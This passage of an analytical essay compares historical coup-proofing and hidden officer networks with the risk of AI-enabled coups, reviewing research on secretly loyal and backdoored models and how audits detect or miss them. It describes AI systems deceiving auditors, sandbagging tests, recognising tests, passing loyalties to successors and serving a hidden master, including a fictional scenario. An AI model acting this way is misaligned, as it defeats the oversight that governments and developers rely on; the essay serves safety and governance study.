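Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups before Asad seized power in 1970, and then none for the rest of the century. But Quinlivan chose regimes that had lasted, so his cases can't show how often coup-proofing fails. He also notes that coups lost their appeal in the region partly because military governments had not solved their countries' problems and defeat in war had damaged the officers' prestige.

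The statistical evidence is more mixed, according to Sudduth's *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016). Jonathan Powell, one of the compilers of the 2011 coup dataset, found in 2012 that countries with large paramilitary forces relative to their armies had fewer coup attempts and fewer successes. The number of separate military organisations made no difference. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found in 2015 that attempts were rarest at a moderate level of counterbalancing, and that counterbalancing had no effect on whether they succeeded. De Bruin, however, found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed. Powell (2017) interprets the evidence more favourably than Sudduth does, and counts De Bruin's work among several studies showing that coup-proofing lowers the risk.

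One reason for the disagreement may be that rulers divide their forces when they already expect a coup. Suppose some rulers face a 20% risk of a coup each year and others 5%, and that counterbalancing halves the risk. If only the first group uses it, their risk falls to 10%, but coups will still be twice as common in countries with rival forces as in countries without them. Researchers try to correct for such differences, but they can't observe how much a ruler feared a coup.

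A parallel force can also become a threat to the ruler. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that formed the largest force in Damascus. When Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him, and he brought other units into the capital to block Rifaat. The two sides faced each other for about a month, during which the religious leaders of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies. The standoff ended when the brothers met and Rifaat gave way.

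Counterbalancing prevented any one force from taking the city quickly. Rifaat's soldiers also had loyalties outside their unit, which weakened his position. Machines programmed to obey Rifaat would have kept obeying him whatever the religious leaders said.

### Weaker armies and angrier citizens

Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union shortly before they attacked Israel in 1973. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its offensive across the Suez Canal. Syria kept them with its reserves and the units that protected the regime, so the divisions that made the first assault had none. When the Syrian Republican Guard finally joined the battle, it seems to have lost much of its armour in a single attack by two battalions.

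Other precautions weaken an army less visibly. An army whose branches may not train together or talk freely will struggle to fight together. Officers who rise through loyalty have less reason to become good commanders, and those the ruler moves every year never get to know their troops. Sudduth cites work by Caitlin Talmadge and others on how such restrictions left Iraq's army unable to carry out complex operations against Iran. Pilster and Böhmelt studied battles between 1965 and 1999 and found that attackers who had coup-proofed more heavily than their opponents lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed.

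Saddam seems to have understood the problem, since he loosened his precautions when he thought he might lose the war. Sudduth describes 2015 research by Brown and colleagues that found coup-proofed regimes turn to alliances and weapons of mass destruction to make up for weak armies.

Guarding against officers can also make it harder to control the public. In her work on secret police, Sheena Greitens argues that rival agencies recruited from one trusted group are useful against plotters, but a ruler who fears revolt does better with a unified service that has informants in every community. Philip Roessler found that African rulers who expelled rival politicians and their ethnic groups from government faced fewer coup attempts. The people they expelled then had a reason to rebel from outside. Powell adds that coup-proofing causes the most trouble in a civil conflict when the ruler is too afraid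 of a coup to send the troops who protect him away from the capital.

### A general's choice

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power must then face the ruler's enemy himself. They therefore reject what the dilemma seems to predict, that a ruler is in most danger from his army when a strong enemy forces him to build it up.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides what forces to give him. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then the outside enemy attacks. Let *A* be the chance that a coup overcomes the ruler's guards, and *E* the chance that the general's forces defeat the enemy. Personal rule is worth 1 to him, and death or prison is worth 0. His present position is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. Loyalty is then worth *Eb* to him, and a coup is worth *EA* − *c*, so he attempts one when

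*E*(*A* − *b*) > *c*

Both chances depend on relative strength. A competent general with forces of strength *m* beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability *m* / (*m* + *x*). Suppose his strength is 4, the guards' is 1, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. His chance against the guards is 80%. If the enemy's strength is also 1, *E* is 80% and the left-hand side is 0.32, so he rebels. If the enemy's strength is 16, *E* falls to 20% and the left-hand side to 0.08, so he stays loyal because the prize is worth less.

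In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how dangerous the enemy is can always find terms that keep the general loyal, though she sometimes has to accept a weaker army. The general may rebel when he knows more about the enemy than she does. If she expects an enemy of strength 16 and gives him forces of strength 4, but he knows the enemy's strength is only 1, he will rebel. If she gives him forces of strength 1, he will stay loyal whichever enemy he faces, but he will have only about a 6% chance of stopping the stronger one. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, makes armies disloyal.

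They also doubt that rulers gain by appointing loyal incompetents. In the full model, competence multiplies the effect of resources, so a general who is twice as competent needs half the troops. A ruler can therefore make a capable general harmless by giving him fewer resources, which also saves money. They cite the careers of Saddam's senior officers after the war with Iran as evidence. The argument assumes that a ruler can judge a general's ability in advance, which is harder in practice.

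Milan Svolik sees the relationship between ruler and army more as a bargain. A ruler who needs the army to hold down the population gives it bargaining power, which officers use to demand money and policies they like. Coups can occur when officers think, perhaps wrongly, that the ruler has broken the agreement. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the most important terms, such as the military budget, are hard to hide from officers who help write them.

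An army can also bring down a ruler by refusing to fight an uprising or a rebellion and letting the outsiders win. Paine (2022) adds this option, defection, to the general's choices in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. The ruler in Paine's model chooses between a competent army and a personalist one tied closely to him. The proofs in *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* show that a competent army's choice between a coup and defection depends on how it expects to fare under the outsiders. It prefers a coup if it expects to fare badly and defection if it expects to fare well. If its expectations are in between, it prefers a coup when the outsiders are weak and defection when they are strong.

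The ruler wants a competent army when outsiders are strong, unless that army would do so well under the outsiders' rule that it has little reason to fight them. In that case, he keeps his personalist army however great the danger. In an earlier paper, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine argued that personalist armies may even be better at putting down opponents who do not threaten a revolution, since their officers have more to lose if the ruler falls. Iraq's secret policemen in 1991 likewise had much to lose if Saddam Hussein fell.

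Some regimes take fewer precautions against their own forces. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that leaders who came to power through a long rebellion had to trust their commanders to win battles, and that this shared history makes later promises between them believable. Saddam had no such history with his generals, but North Vietnam's leaders did. They had little fear of a coup and relaxed their political control over the army during the war with the United States.

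### Machines in place of trusted men

The number of people a ruler can trust has limited the size of the loyal force he can build. Alawites, the minority to which Asad belonged, were about 12% of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians, compared with about 20 per 1,000 in the Northern Ireland conflict. Filling a division with 10,000 ordinary soldiers takes a community of more than 70,000 people, even if every man of that age joins. Machines that reliably obeyed the ruler would remove this limit. With them, Saddam could have expanded his Guard to twenty-eight brigades without recruiting students he didn't trust.

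If the machines were also good soldiers, a ruler would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, at least among his troops. With a machine that reliably obeyed him, the choice between *b* and the value of personal rule would not arise, however well he armed it. He could let units train together and send his best forces to the front. The states that gave up the most military strength to prevent coups would gain the most from automation, so their rulers may be among the most eager to adopt it.

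But whoever can change what the machines do would then be in the general's position. This might be the supplier's chief executive, or a few technicians who install updates. Someone who can alter a widely used system might control most of an army, which is more than a human general usually commands. The ruler also knows less than the supplier about what the system can do, and this kind of ignorance causes trouble in McMahon and Slantchev's model.

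Their model gives another reason to worry about a company that is far ahead of its rivals. A strong foreign enemy deters a general from attempting a coup because he might lose the country soon after taking it. If the company's technology could defeat any foreign army, *E* would be close to 1 and this deterrent would disappear. With the earlier values for *b* and *c*, an executive would attempt a coup whenever his chance of defeating the government's guards exceeded 50%.

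Davidson and colleagues expect the threat of war to cause hasty deployment with weak safeguards. The danger may be greater once the threat has passed. In the model, a general with forces of 4 stays loyal while the enemy's strength is 16, but rebels if the enemy's strength falls to 1 and he keeps his army. A government that built an automated force in a hurry would still have it in peacetime, with the same flaws.

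The loyalty problem would also affect which systems a government buys, because the most capable supplier may be the one it trusts least. The government could try to keep suppliers under control by buying from several, but then some of its forces would use inferior systems. Svolik's argument about repression would also apply to suppliers. A government that could not police its cities without one company's updates would find it hard to refuse that company's requests on tax or regulation.

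The transition to an automated force could be dangerous too, because that force could eventually take soldiers' jobs, budget and influence. Sudduth reports an argument by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that soldiers may overthrow a government before it can cut what it has promised them. McMahon and Slantchev find this kind of argument weak, because nobody can disband an army overnight and a government that still fears its army has good reason to keep paying it. But if machines could replace most soldiers within a year or two, officers would have less reason to believe the government's promises and less time to act on their doubts.

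### Three suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want enough independent suppliers of autonomous weapons that no single supplier could stage a coup by corrupting its own systems. They call this a balance of production. Its value depends on how many suppliers a plotter must corrupt and whether one supplier's failure makes failures at others more likely.

Suppose there are three suppliers with equal shares of the force, and each has a 10% chance of being compromised. If a coup needs the systems of two of them, the risk is

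3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

provided the three are independent. If all three use AI from one developer, and any compromise happens there, the risk is 10%, the same as with a single supplier.

| Suppliers whose systems a coup needs | Risk if all three are independent | Risk if all share one origin |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 10% |
| Two | 2.8% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 10% |

The first row shows how using several suppliers could make a coup easier. If one corrupted third of the force can take power while the other two thirds stand idle, three suppliers give a plotter three chances. Having several suppliers helps only if the uncorrupted systems, or human soldiers, would resist. This is consistent with De Bruin's explanation of why rival forces matter and Quinlivan's point that a ruler's protectors have to be active. Rules that require military AI to do nothing in a constitutional crisis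 would therefore weaken the case for buying it from several companies.

Davidson and colleagues warn that several seemingly independent arms makers might all design their weapons with AI from the same leading developer, so the researchers want different AI projects to supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. A developer working in haste might also reuse the same software in many weapons, allowing a hacker to break into most of them through one vulnerability.

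Partial independence still helps. Suppose a shared component has a 5% chance of compromising all three suppliers at once, and separate failures bring each supplier's total risk to 10%. The chance that at least two are compromised is then about 5.8%. That is roughly twice what it would be if the suppliers were fully independent, but still lower than the 10% risk for any one supplier.

The three forces need not be the same size. The parallel armies Quinlivan studied were often much smaller than the regular army, but they were stationed near the capital and armed well enough to fight. A government that bought most of its machines from the best supplier might get much of the protection it needed by placing independent ones around a few critical sites. Historical evidence gives this some support, since Powell's earlier study found that the relative size of paramilitary forces mattered and the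 number of organisations did not. But some of the forces guarding those sites would not be the government's most capable.

### One project or several

Some people in the United States have called for a single national project to develop advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues advise against this unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and its own checks might rely on AI systems that were already compromised. No rival systems of similar ability would be available to monitor them. The armed forces would depend on one source for all their advanced AI, and a project without competitors would have less reason to share its best systems with others.

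Kzar's 1973 coup attempt is a small-scale example of the same weakness, since he alone was in charge of watching for plots. Saddam's regime responded by creating more agencies.

There are also good arguments for a single project, which could slow a race between developers, invest more in safety and protect its systems better against foreign spies. In the example above, it would be safer than three independent suppliers if its chance of being compromised were below 2.8%, which means cutting the risk by almost three quarters. Better security might reduce the risk from foreign hackers that much, but is less likely to do so for the risk from the project's own director, who would have some say over the security and more power than the head of any of the three companies.

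Davidson and colleagues suggest that if a government centralises AI development, it should let several organisations sell access to the systems that the central project trains. This would make it harder for a few officials to keep the best AI for themselves. It would do little about secret loyalties, because all the organisations would be selling access to systems from the same developer.

Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing command of autonomous weapons, both by requiring joint approval for orders and by giving each junior officer a small group of the weapons. A general who wanted to use many of them in a coup would then have to persuade junior officers, any of whom might refuse, just as in a coup that relies on human troops.

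An army with divided command might be slower than one under a single commander. Quinlivan found that Arab regular and parallel armies could fight well together in carefully planned operations under commanders the regime trusted, but did badly when they had to improvise. A government that expects a war to be decided in minutes will be tempted to remove junior officers from the chain of command.

### Protection for whoever holds office

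Coup-proofing protects the person at the top, whether or not he respects the law. Asad communicated with his subordinates mostly by phoning them, and only a handful of people, perhaps three or four security chiefs, could phone him. The rival agencies all watched one another, but none was assigned to watch him. The same arrangement would help a president close the legislature, because any general who tried to stop him would have to fight several other forces that answered directly to the president.

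Saddam filled the capital's forces with his own supporters while he was still serving under another president. He took the presidency in July 1979, and within a week he began a massive purge of the party and of the council that formally ruled the country.

Buying from several suppliers has the same limitation. If every system is built to obey the head of state, using several honest suppliers gives no protection against him. Davidson and colleagues partly avoid this problem with their rule that no single person, including the president, should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

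That rule can block a self-coup, but it could also help generals carry out an ordinary coup. If a president needs the agreement of several generals before he can use the machines, plotters among them can withhold it while their colleagues surround his office. Davidson and colleagues also want legislative committees to oversee any central AI project. Such powers are safer with legislators, or with the judges who might veto unlawful orders, than with generals, because legislators and judges can obstruct a president but have no troops they could use to replace him.

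## Hidden networks in armies and secret loyalties in AI

A ruler who surrounds the palace with loyal men has to be able to tell who is loyal. Hidden networks of officers have got around this precaution because their members looked like other officers until they acted. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI systems could likewise seem to serve an army while secretly serving one person.

### Egypt's Free Officers

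Gamal Abdel Nasser and most of the other founders of the Free Officers entered Egypt's military academy in the late 1930s, soon after it began admitting cadets from modest families. Many of them fought in the Palestine war of 1948 and blamed the king and his generals for losing it. In 1949 Nasser formed a founding committee with a few friends from this group. Each brought in officers he already knew, and they organised in small cells whose members knew few people in other cells. Some were communists and some were close to the Muslim Brotherhood, but Nasser insisted that the group answer to no outside party.

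The government nearly caught Nasser in May 1949, when the prime minister personally questioned him about his contacts with the Brotherhood, then let him go. Around the new year of 1952, his group took the risk of backing General Muhammad Naguib for president of the Cairo officers' club, and Naguib beat the king's candidate. Officers who disliked the king could now see how many colleagues agreed with them, without anyone having to admit to a conspiracy. The king saw this too and dissolved the club's board that July.

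The Free Officers then heard that the palace had some of their names, and brought forward a coup they had planned for August. On the night of 22 July the plan leaked, and the chief of staff summoned his commanders to headquarters to stop it. Colonel Youssef Seddik, one of the plotters, had misunderstood the timetable and set out about an hour early. He met some of the commanders on the road, arrested them, and captured the headquarters with the chief of staff inside. His men also briefly detained Nasser. About a hundred officers took part that night, and the coup might well have failed if Seddik had set out on time.

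### The Portuguese captains

The Portuguese captains who overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974 were much less secretive. Their movement began as a complaint about a July 1973 decree that hurt their careers. It let conscript officers become regulars after a short course and count their earlier service toward seniority, which put them ahead of captains who had completed the full academy course. That September, well over a hundred officers met on a farm near Évora and signed a protest. The prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, soon backed down, but by then the captains were discussing the wars in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea, which they thought Portugal could not win, and the regime that refused to end them.

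Caetano's government knew about the discontent and transferred one of the organisers, Vasco Lourenço, to the Azores. On 14 March 1974 it held a ceremony for the generals to pledge their loyalty. The two most prominent, Francisco da Costa Gomes and António de Spínola, stayed away and lost their posts. Two days later a regiment at Caldas da Rainha set out for Lisbon, found that no other unit had moved, and turned back. The government arrested about 200 men.

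Forty days later, the rest of the movement overthrew Caetano within a day. Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho had written the plan and sent each unit its orders shortly beforehand. The first of two songs on the radio was the signal to get ready, and the second, played soon after midnight on 25 April, was the signal to go. The movement had survived exposure because so many officers shared the captains' grievance that arresting some did not stop the others. The loyalty ceremony had also tested the wrong people, since captains commanded the companies that moved.

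### Turkey in 2016

Turkey's government blames the failed coup of 15 July 2016 on a network loyal to Fethullah Gülen, a preacher then living in Pennsylvania. Gülen denied ordering the coup. According to Turkish prosecutors, his movement picked out promising boys in its schools and dormitories, gave some of them the answers to military entrance examinations, and told them to hide their beliefs once they were in uniform. Each officer supposedly reported to a civilian handler, so he could expose that handler but few other officers in the network.

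The movement's alleged influence over promotions is especially important. In 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers of planning an earlier coup, known as Sledgehammer. Much of the evidence was digital, and some documents dated 2003 contained traces of software created years later. A retrial acquitted the defendants in 2015, but by then other officers had taken their posts. Many Turks, including critics of the government, believe that Gülen's followers in the police and judiciary fabricated the case to open those posts to their own people.

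Officers with ties to the Gülen movement almost certainly took part in the 2016 coup attempt. It remains disputed how many of the rebels were followers and whether Gülen or anyone close to him gave the order. Some of the men who confessed had visible injuries, and some of those men later retracted their confessions. The foreign affairs committee of Britain's House of Commons concluded in 2017 that individual Gülenists had been involved, but that the evidence against the organisation and its leaders was largely circumstantial. Other officers may have joined because they disliked President Erdoğan, wanted promotion or were obeying a superior. The general staff counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5% of the armed forces. They included conscripts and cadets, many of whom said they had thought they were on an exercise.

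The plotters were short of time because they expected the annual promotion board in August to dismiss many of them. On the afternoon of the coup, an army pilot told the intelligence service what he had heard. The plotters then moved the start from three in the morning to that evening, when people were still awake and could come out to stop them.

Afterward, the state searched for the rest of the network. Its intelligence service had obtained data from the server of ByLock, a messaging app that it said only Gülenists used. Courts treated use of the app as near proof of membership. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of a teacher whose conviction rested mainly on this evidence.

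### Italy's P2 lodge

A hidden network can also work through civilian institutions. In March 1981 Italian magistrates investigating the banker Michele Sindona searched the offices of Licio Gelli, the head of a secret Masonic lodge called Propaganda Due, or P2. They found Gelli's membership list, which named 962 people, including ministers, members of parliament, generals and the heads of the intelligence services. Many of those listed denied being members. The scandal brought down the government. Nobody had reported the lodge as a plot, and the magistrates came across the list while investigating something else.

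### The argument about secret loyalties

In Davidson and colleagues' account, an AI system with a secret loyalty adapts to each situation to serve its hidden master. It might deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it, or give its master's opponents poor advice. A backdoor, by contrast, makes a system misbehave in response to a few inputs chosen in advance.

They expect the first such system to be the hardest to create, because human researchers or honest AI systems might notice and object. Later ones would be easier, since loyal systems would by then be helping to build their successors. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a later Forethought page, says the danger could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

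Davidson and colleagues think auditors might detect secret loyalties by testing systems very thoroughly, examining their internal workings or finding evidence in the training data. But they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or that the company may not let them see enough.

A fictional scenario in their paper combines these elements. In 2030 the United States merges its leading AI work into Project Prometheus, led by Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the project nears superintelligence, he starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers don't detect it, because no other organisation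 has AI as good as his. The army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves doesn't begin as a plotter, which makes the story more believable. But his plan can work only if no rival has AI good enough to check his and nobody who might object can see what he tells his AI workforce. His order is a single act by one identifiable person, and a colleague who read it could end the plot.

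The idea that AI systems will pass loyalties on to their successors is also still a forecast. Researchers have shown that one model can pick up a simple trait from another, such as a fondness for owls. But none of the work discussed here shows an AI system designing its own successor and deliberately making it loyal to a particular person.

### Spies, officers and copies

Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy. Dave Banerjee makes a similar comparison in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He thinks AI would be easier to watch than a human sleeper agent because overseers can read much of a model's written reasoning and close off private channels, as if the agent were permanently wired to a brain scanner. He adds that a superintelligent system might evade all of these measures.

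Like Reeves's machines, an officer network consists of many armed insiders who can act together. A spy is a good comparison for the deception, but most spies pass on information and don't command troops.

| | Human spy | Officer network | Secretly loyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the loyalty | Money, belief or pressure | Friendship and shared grievances, sometimes an outside movement | Whoever controlled the training |
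| Growth | Usually none | One trusted recruit at a time | Copying, or building successors |
| Power | Mostly information | Command of troops | Whatever the institution hands over |
| If investigators catch one | They lose one agent's cover | They expose part of the network | They have reason to suspect every copy |

Officer networks are the better comparison for numbers and armed force, but a misleading one for recruitment. Nasser spent about three years recruiting people he trusted, and each approach could have exposed him. A plotter does not have to recruit AI copies, and so avoids the stage at which human plots often leak. The copies are also unlikely to back out, or to report the plot on the afternoon of the coup as the Turkish pilot did.

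But copies of an AI system also share any fault. After Caldas da Rainha, the Portuguese government held 200 prisoners, but the conspiracy still functioned because the other officers were different people with their own contacts. If an investigator proves that one copy of an AI system has a secret loyalty, the government can withdraw every copy, provided it has a replacement and the person who corrupted the system does not control the off switch.

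The alleged Gülenists are said to have advanced by removing rivals and filling the vacancies. In AI development, the close equivalent of influence over promotions would be an AI system helping to choose and train its successors. Such a system would have more influence than any personnel office, because it could shape its successors as well as select them.

Timing would also matter for AI networks. The Free Officers and the Turkish plotters both acted when they expected a purge. The equivalent for an AI system is replacement or further training, either of which might remove a secret loyalty that no one had detected. Banerjee points out that developers keep updating their leading models after release. Because a model may be obsolete in months, while an officer may hold a useful command for years, the argument depends heavily on the loyalty passing from one generation of models to the next.

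Hidden networks in armies and secret loyalties in AI differ most in where the loyalty comes from. The Portuguese captains had a real grievance, which won them sympathy outside the movement. When a brigadier ordered tank crews to fire on one of the captains' columns in Lisbon on 25 April, the crews refused. But aggrieved officers also reveal their discontent when they sign protests, circulate leaflets or vote against the king's candidate. A loyalty that someone puts into an AI system produces none of these warning signs.

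The network that Turkish prosecutors describe is therefore the closest human parallel to secret loyalties in AI. They say that before the network's members joined the army, people outside it instilled in them a loyalty to a man with no military rank. It is also the case whose facts are least certain.

Sledgehammer suggests that a plotter who controlled the audits could have honest AI systems withdrawn as disloyal and replaced with his own. The comparison with spies leaves out this danger.

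Someone who deliberately gives an AI system a secret loyalty may at least leave evidence. Banerjee expects that an attacker would use AI systems to do the technical research and would have to instruct them in ordinary language. He therefore recommends monitoring what people ask these systems to do, which may be easier than monitoring the systems themselves. Training data and code could provide further evidence, as Gelli's list did, if someone like Reeves could not delete them.

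### What audits have found

An investigator can question an AI system thousands of times, and the system need not remember any earlier attempt. If a hidden loyalty showed itself in one test conversation out of 1,000, then 5,000 conversations would reveal it with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The calculation assumes that the tests include the situations in which the loyalty shows. If it shows only in situations that nobody thinks to test, a million conversations may not reveal it. A system might also recognise a test and behave well, much as a disloyal general could have attended Caetano's ceremony.

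In a 2024 paper known as "sleeper agents", Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that hidden behaviour could survive safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues then tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated scoring used to train it, and to deny having this aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The study covered only one model with one aim, and the teams knew there was something to find.

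In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. In each attempt, the investigator had ten guesses at a model's behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% using the best tool, which automatically generated many varied texts for the model to continue.

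The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools for reading a model's internal workings helped with the easiest type but on average did slightly worse than plain conversation on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly reports that one such tool revealed a planted quirk much better in some models than in others, even though the models showed the quirk equally strongly. A method that works on researchers' test models may therefore fail on a model that a real plotter has trained differently.

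The first experiment on a loyalty to a particular person was more discouraging. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made test models in three sizes that encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only in narrow circumstances, where they did so about 70% of the time. Auditors could only converse with the models or give them text to continue. When they did not know which politician the model favoured, they found nothing with five standard techniques, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the name, the techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time.

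Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. In one set, it gave its highest rating to seven conversations, five of which came from the planted material. In a set with a smaller share of planted material, it gave that rating to three, one of which was planted. The numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attack might escape this kind of screening. The method is also useless to an auditor who can't see the data.

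Newer methods find signals that questioning misses. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a little extra training on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, and allowed only a small part of each model to change. A model that already had the behaviour in some hidden context learned to show it openly faster than one that did not. In five pairs of models, this method identified which model had the hidden behaviour, while ten prompting techniques did not. It also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from an ordinary one. The auditor doesn't have to know when the behaviour appears, but does have to guess roughly what it is. Kane and colleagues did not try the method on a secret loyalty or in a realistic audit.

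Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looked for hidden aims in answers that seemed normal. Some answers came from a model with secret instructions to want to harm the user but behave helpfully, and others from the same model without those instructions. Amram used a version of the model from before it was trained as an assistant to calculate how likely each answer would be if the writer had the harmful aim. Given 30 answers from each source, this method ranked the secretly hostile source higher about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 48% for GPT-4.1 when asked directly. However, the models were small, and their aims came from instructions, which may leave different traces from a loyalty acquired in training.

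Looking inside a model may help most when its lies are convincing. In one experiment in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a model gave false answers to questions it could answer correctly. A detector that relied only on the model's output did worse as the false answers became more confident. Its score, on the same scale as Amram's, fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of a detector that read the model's internal activity stayed near 0.95. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of lie.

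Kane's and Amram's methods both require a suspicion to test, but this is less of a problem for secret loyalties than for other hidden aims. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 people investigators should check first, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if they include every insider with access to training. Testing 25 people in 100 situations each, with 20 conversations per situation, would take 50,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 people would take four million. Banerjee considers the list of suspects manageable, but Lamerton and Roger think that trying every combination of person and situation would cost too much. A large developer could probably afford the shorter search, but the 100 situations may not include one that would reveal the loyalty.

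A positive result could also be misleading. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full information, their smallest loyal model favoured the politician in 40% of the audits. The same model without the loyalty appeared to do so in 70%, because it also responded badly to extreme requests. An auditor who tested only for loyalty to that politician could have wrongly concluded that this second model was loyal. Comparing the results with those for other politicians and other models reduces this risk.

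An AI model can favour someone without anyone having intended it to. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns the company, before answering some political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI described this as unintended and said it happened because the model had information about who made it. If so, this was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had put it there on purpose.

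The agenda summarises a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), which says that researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties, and that nobody yet knows whether current methods could produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its master. Reeves needs a model that can do this. The poor results of audits so far therefore show that a narrow loyalty can escape notice, but they are weaker evidence about whether one broad enough for a coup could. A model with a broader loyalty would have more chances to give itself away, but might also be better at recognising when someone was watching.

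A second developer's AI could help with the checking, since one plotter is unlikely to have corrupted both companies. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave outsiders with weaker tools, as in the Reeves scenario. Access would also matter, because a government that can only converse with a military system it buys is in the same position as the fourth team in the 2025 experiment. It could ask for the training data and access to the model's internal workings before it signs the contract, when the supplier still has a reason to agree.

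## Seizures of power by leaders already in office

A president who wants AI systems to be loyal to him doesn't have to hide it. He can argue openly that government AI systems should take his orders, as officials and soldiers do, so auditors have no secret loyalty to find. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that this spares a head of state the technical problem a company would face. Davidson also thinks mature democracies are more exposed to their own leaders than to their generals. They have withstood military coups well, but some have recently let elected leaders remove checks on their own power.

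Davidson calls any seizure of power by a leader already in office an executive coup, whether it takes one night or fifteen years. But a leader who closes parliament overnight needs soldiers immediately, while one who weakens it law by law mainly needs votes, friendly judges and time. AI could therefore help with one method and do little for the other.

### Sudden and gradual seizures

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo argued that military coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, and that subtler methods had taken their place. These included executive aggrandizement and tilting elections long before the vote, for instance by hampering the press or keeping rivals off the ballot. Bermeo saw this shift partly as a result of earlier successes. Foreign governments had learned to punish coups and blatant fraud, so ambitious leaders chose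 methods that were harder to condemn. Gradual change also gives opponents no obvious moment to rally.

Self-coups have since come back. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that a third of all self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1946 had occurred in the previous ten years. They think that foreign governments have become less willing to punish such leaders and that politics has become more centred on individuals. Slow erosion has also continued, so Bermeo was right about the new methods but too hopeful about self-coups.

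Scholars disagree about where a self-coup ends and aggrandizement begins. Chin and Wright require an illegal act, so they leave out Bolivia's Evo Morales, who got past his term limit in 2017 with court approval. Zhu, in *coups and autocoups*, counts only leaders who stay in office beyond their original term, legally or illegally. By that rule, Alberto Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in 1992 became an "autocoup" only in 1993, when a new constitution let him run again.

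### How many self-coups succeed

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) has the largest count of self-coups, with 147 between 1950 and 2022. Goldsmith combined eight earlier datasets with his own research, and found another 90 events that met only some of his criteria. With so many borderline cases, any total depends heavily on how "self-coup" is defined.

Chin and Wright count only self-coup attempts by elected leaders and find 46 since 1945. Their examples come from Latin America, the Caribbean, North Africa, East Asia and the United States. They also say that self-coups that produce "leaders for life" are becoming more common in Africa. Over half of the attempts targeted the legislature or the courts, and about 40% aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration.

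More than four in five self-coups succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A president already gives the orders, while a colonel has to win that authority, and officers who wait to see what happens in effect leave the president in charge. But both rates include only attempts that someone thought worth making, and the rate for self-coups rests on nine failures at most. Chin and Wright add that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, although their list includes Donald Trump's failed attempt to overturn the 2020 American election.

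### Lima and Guatemala City

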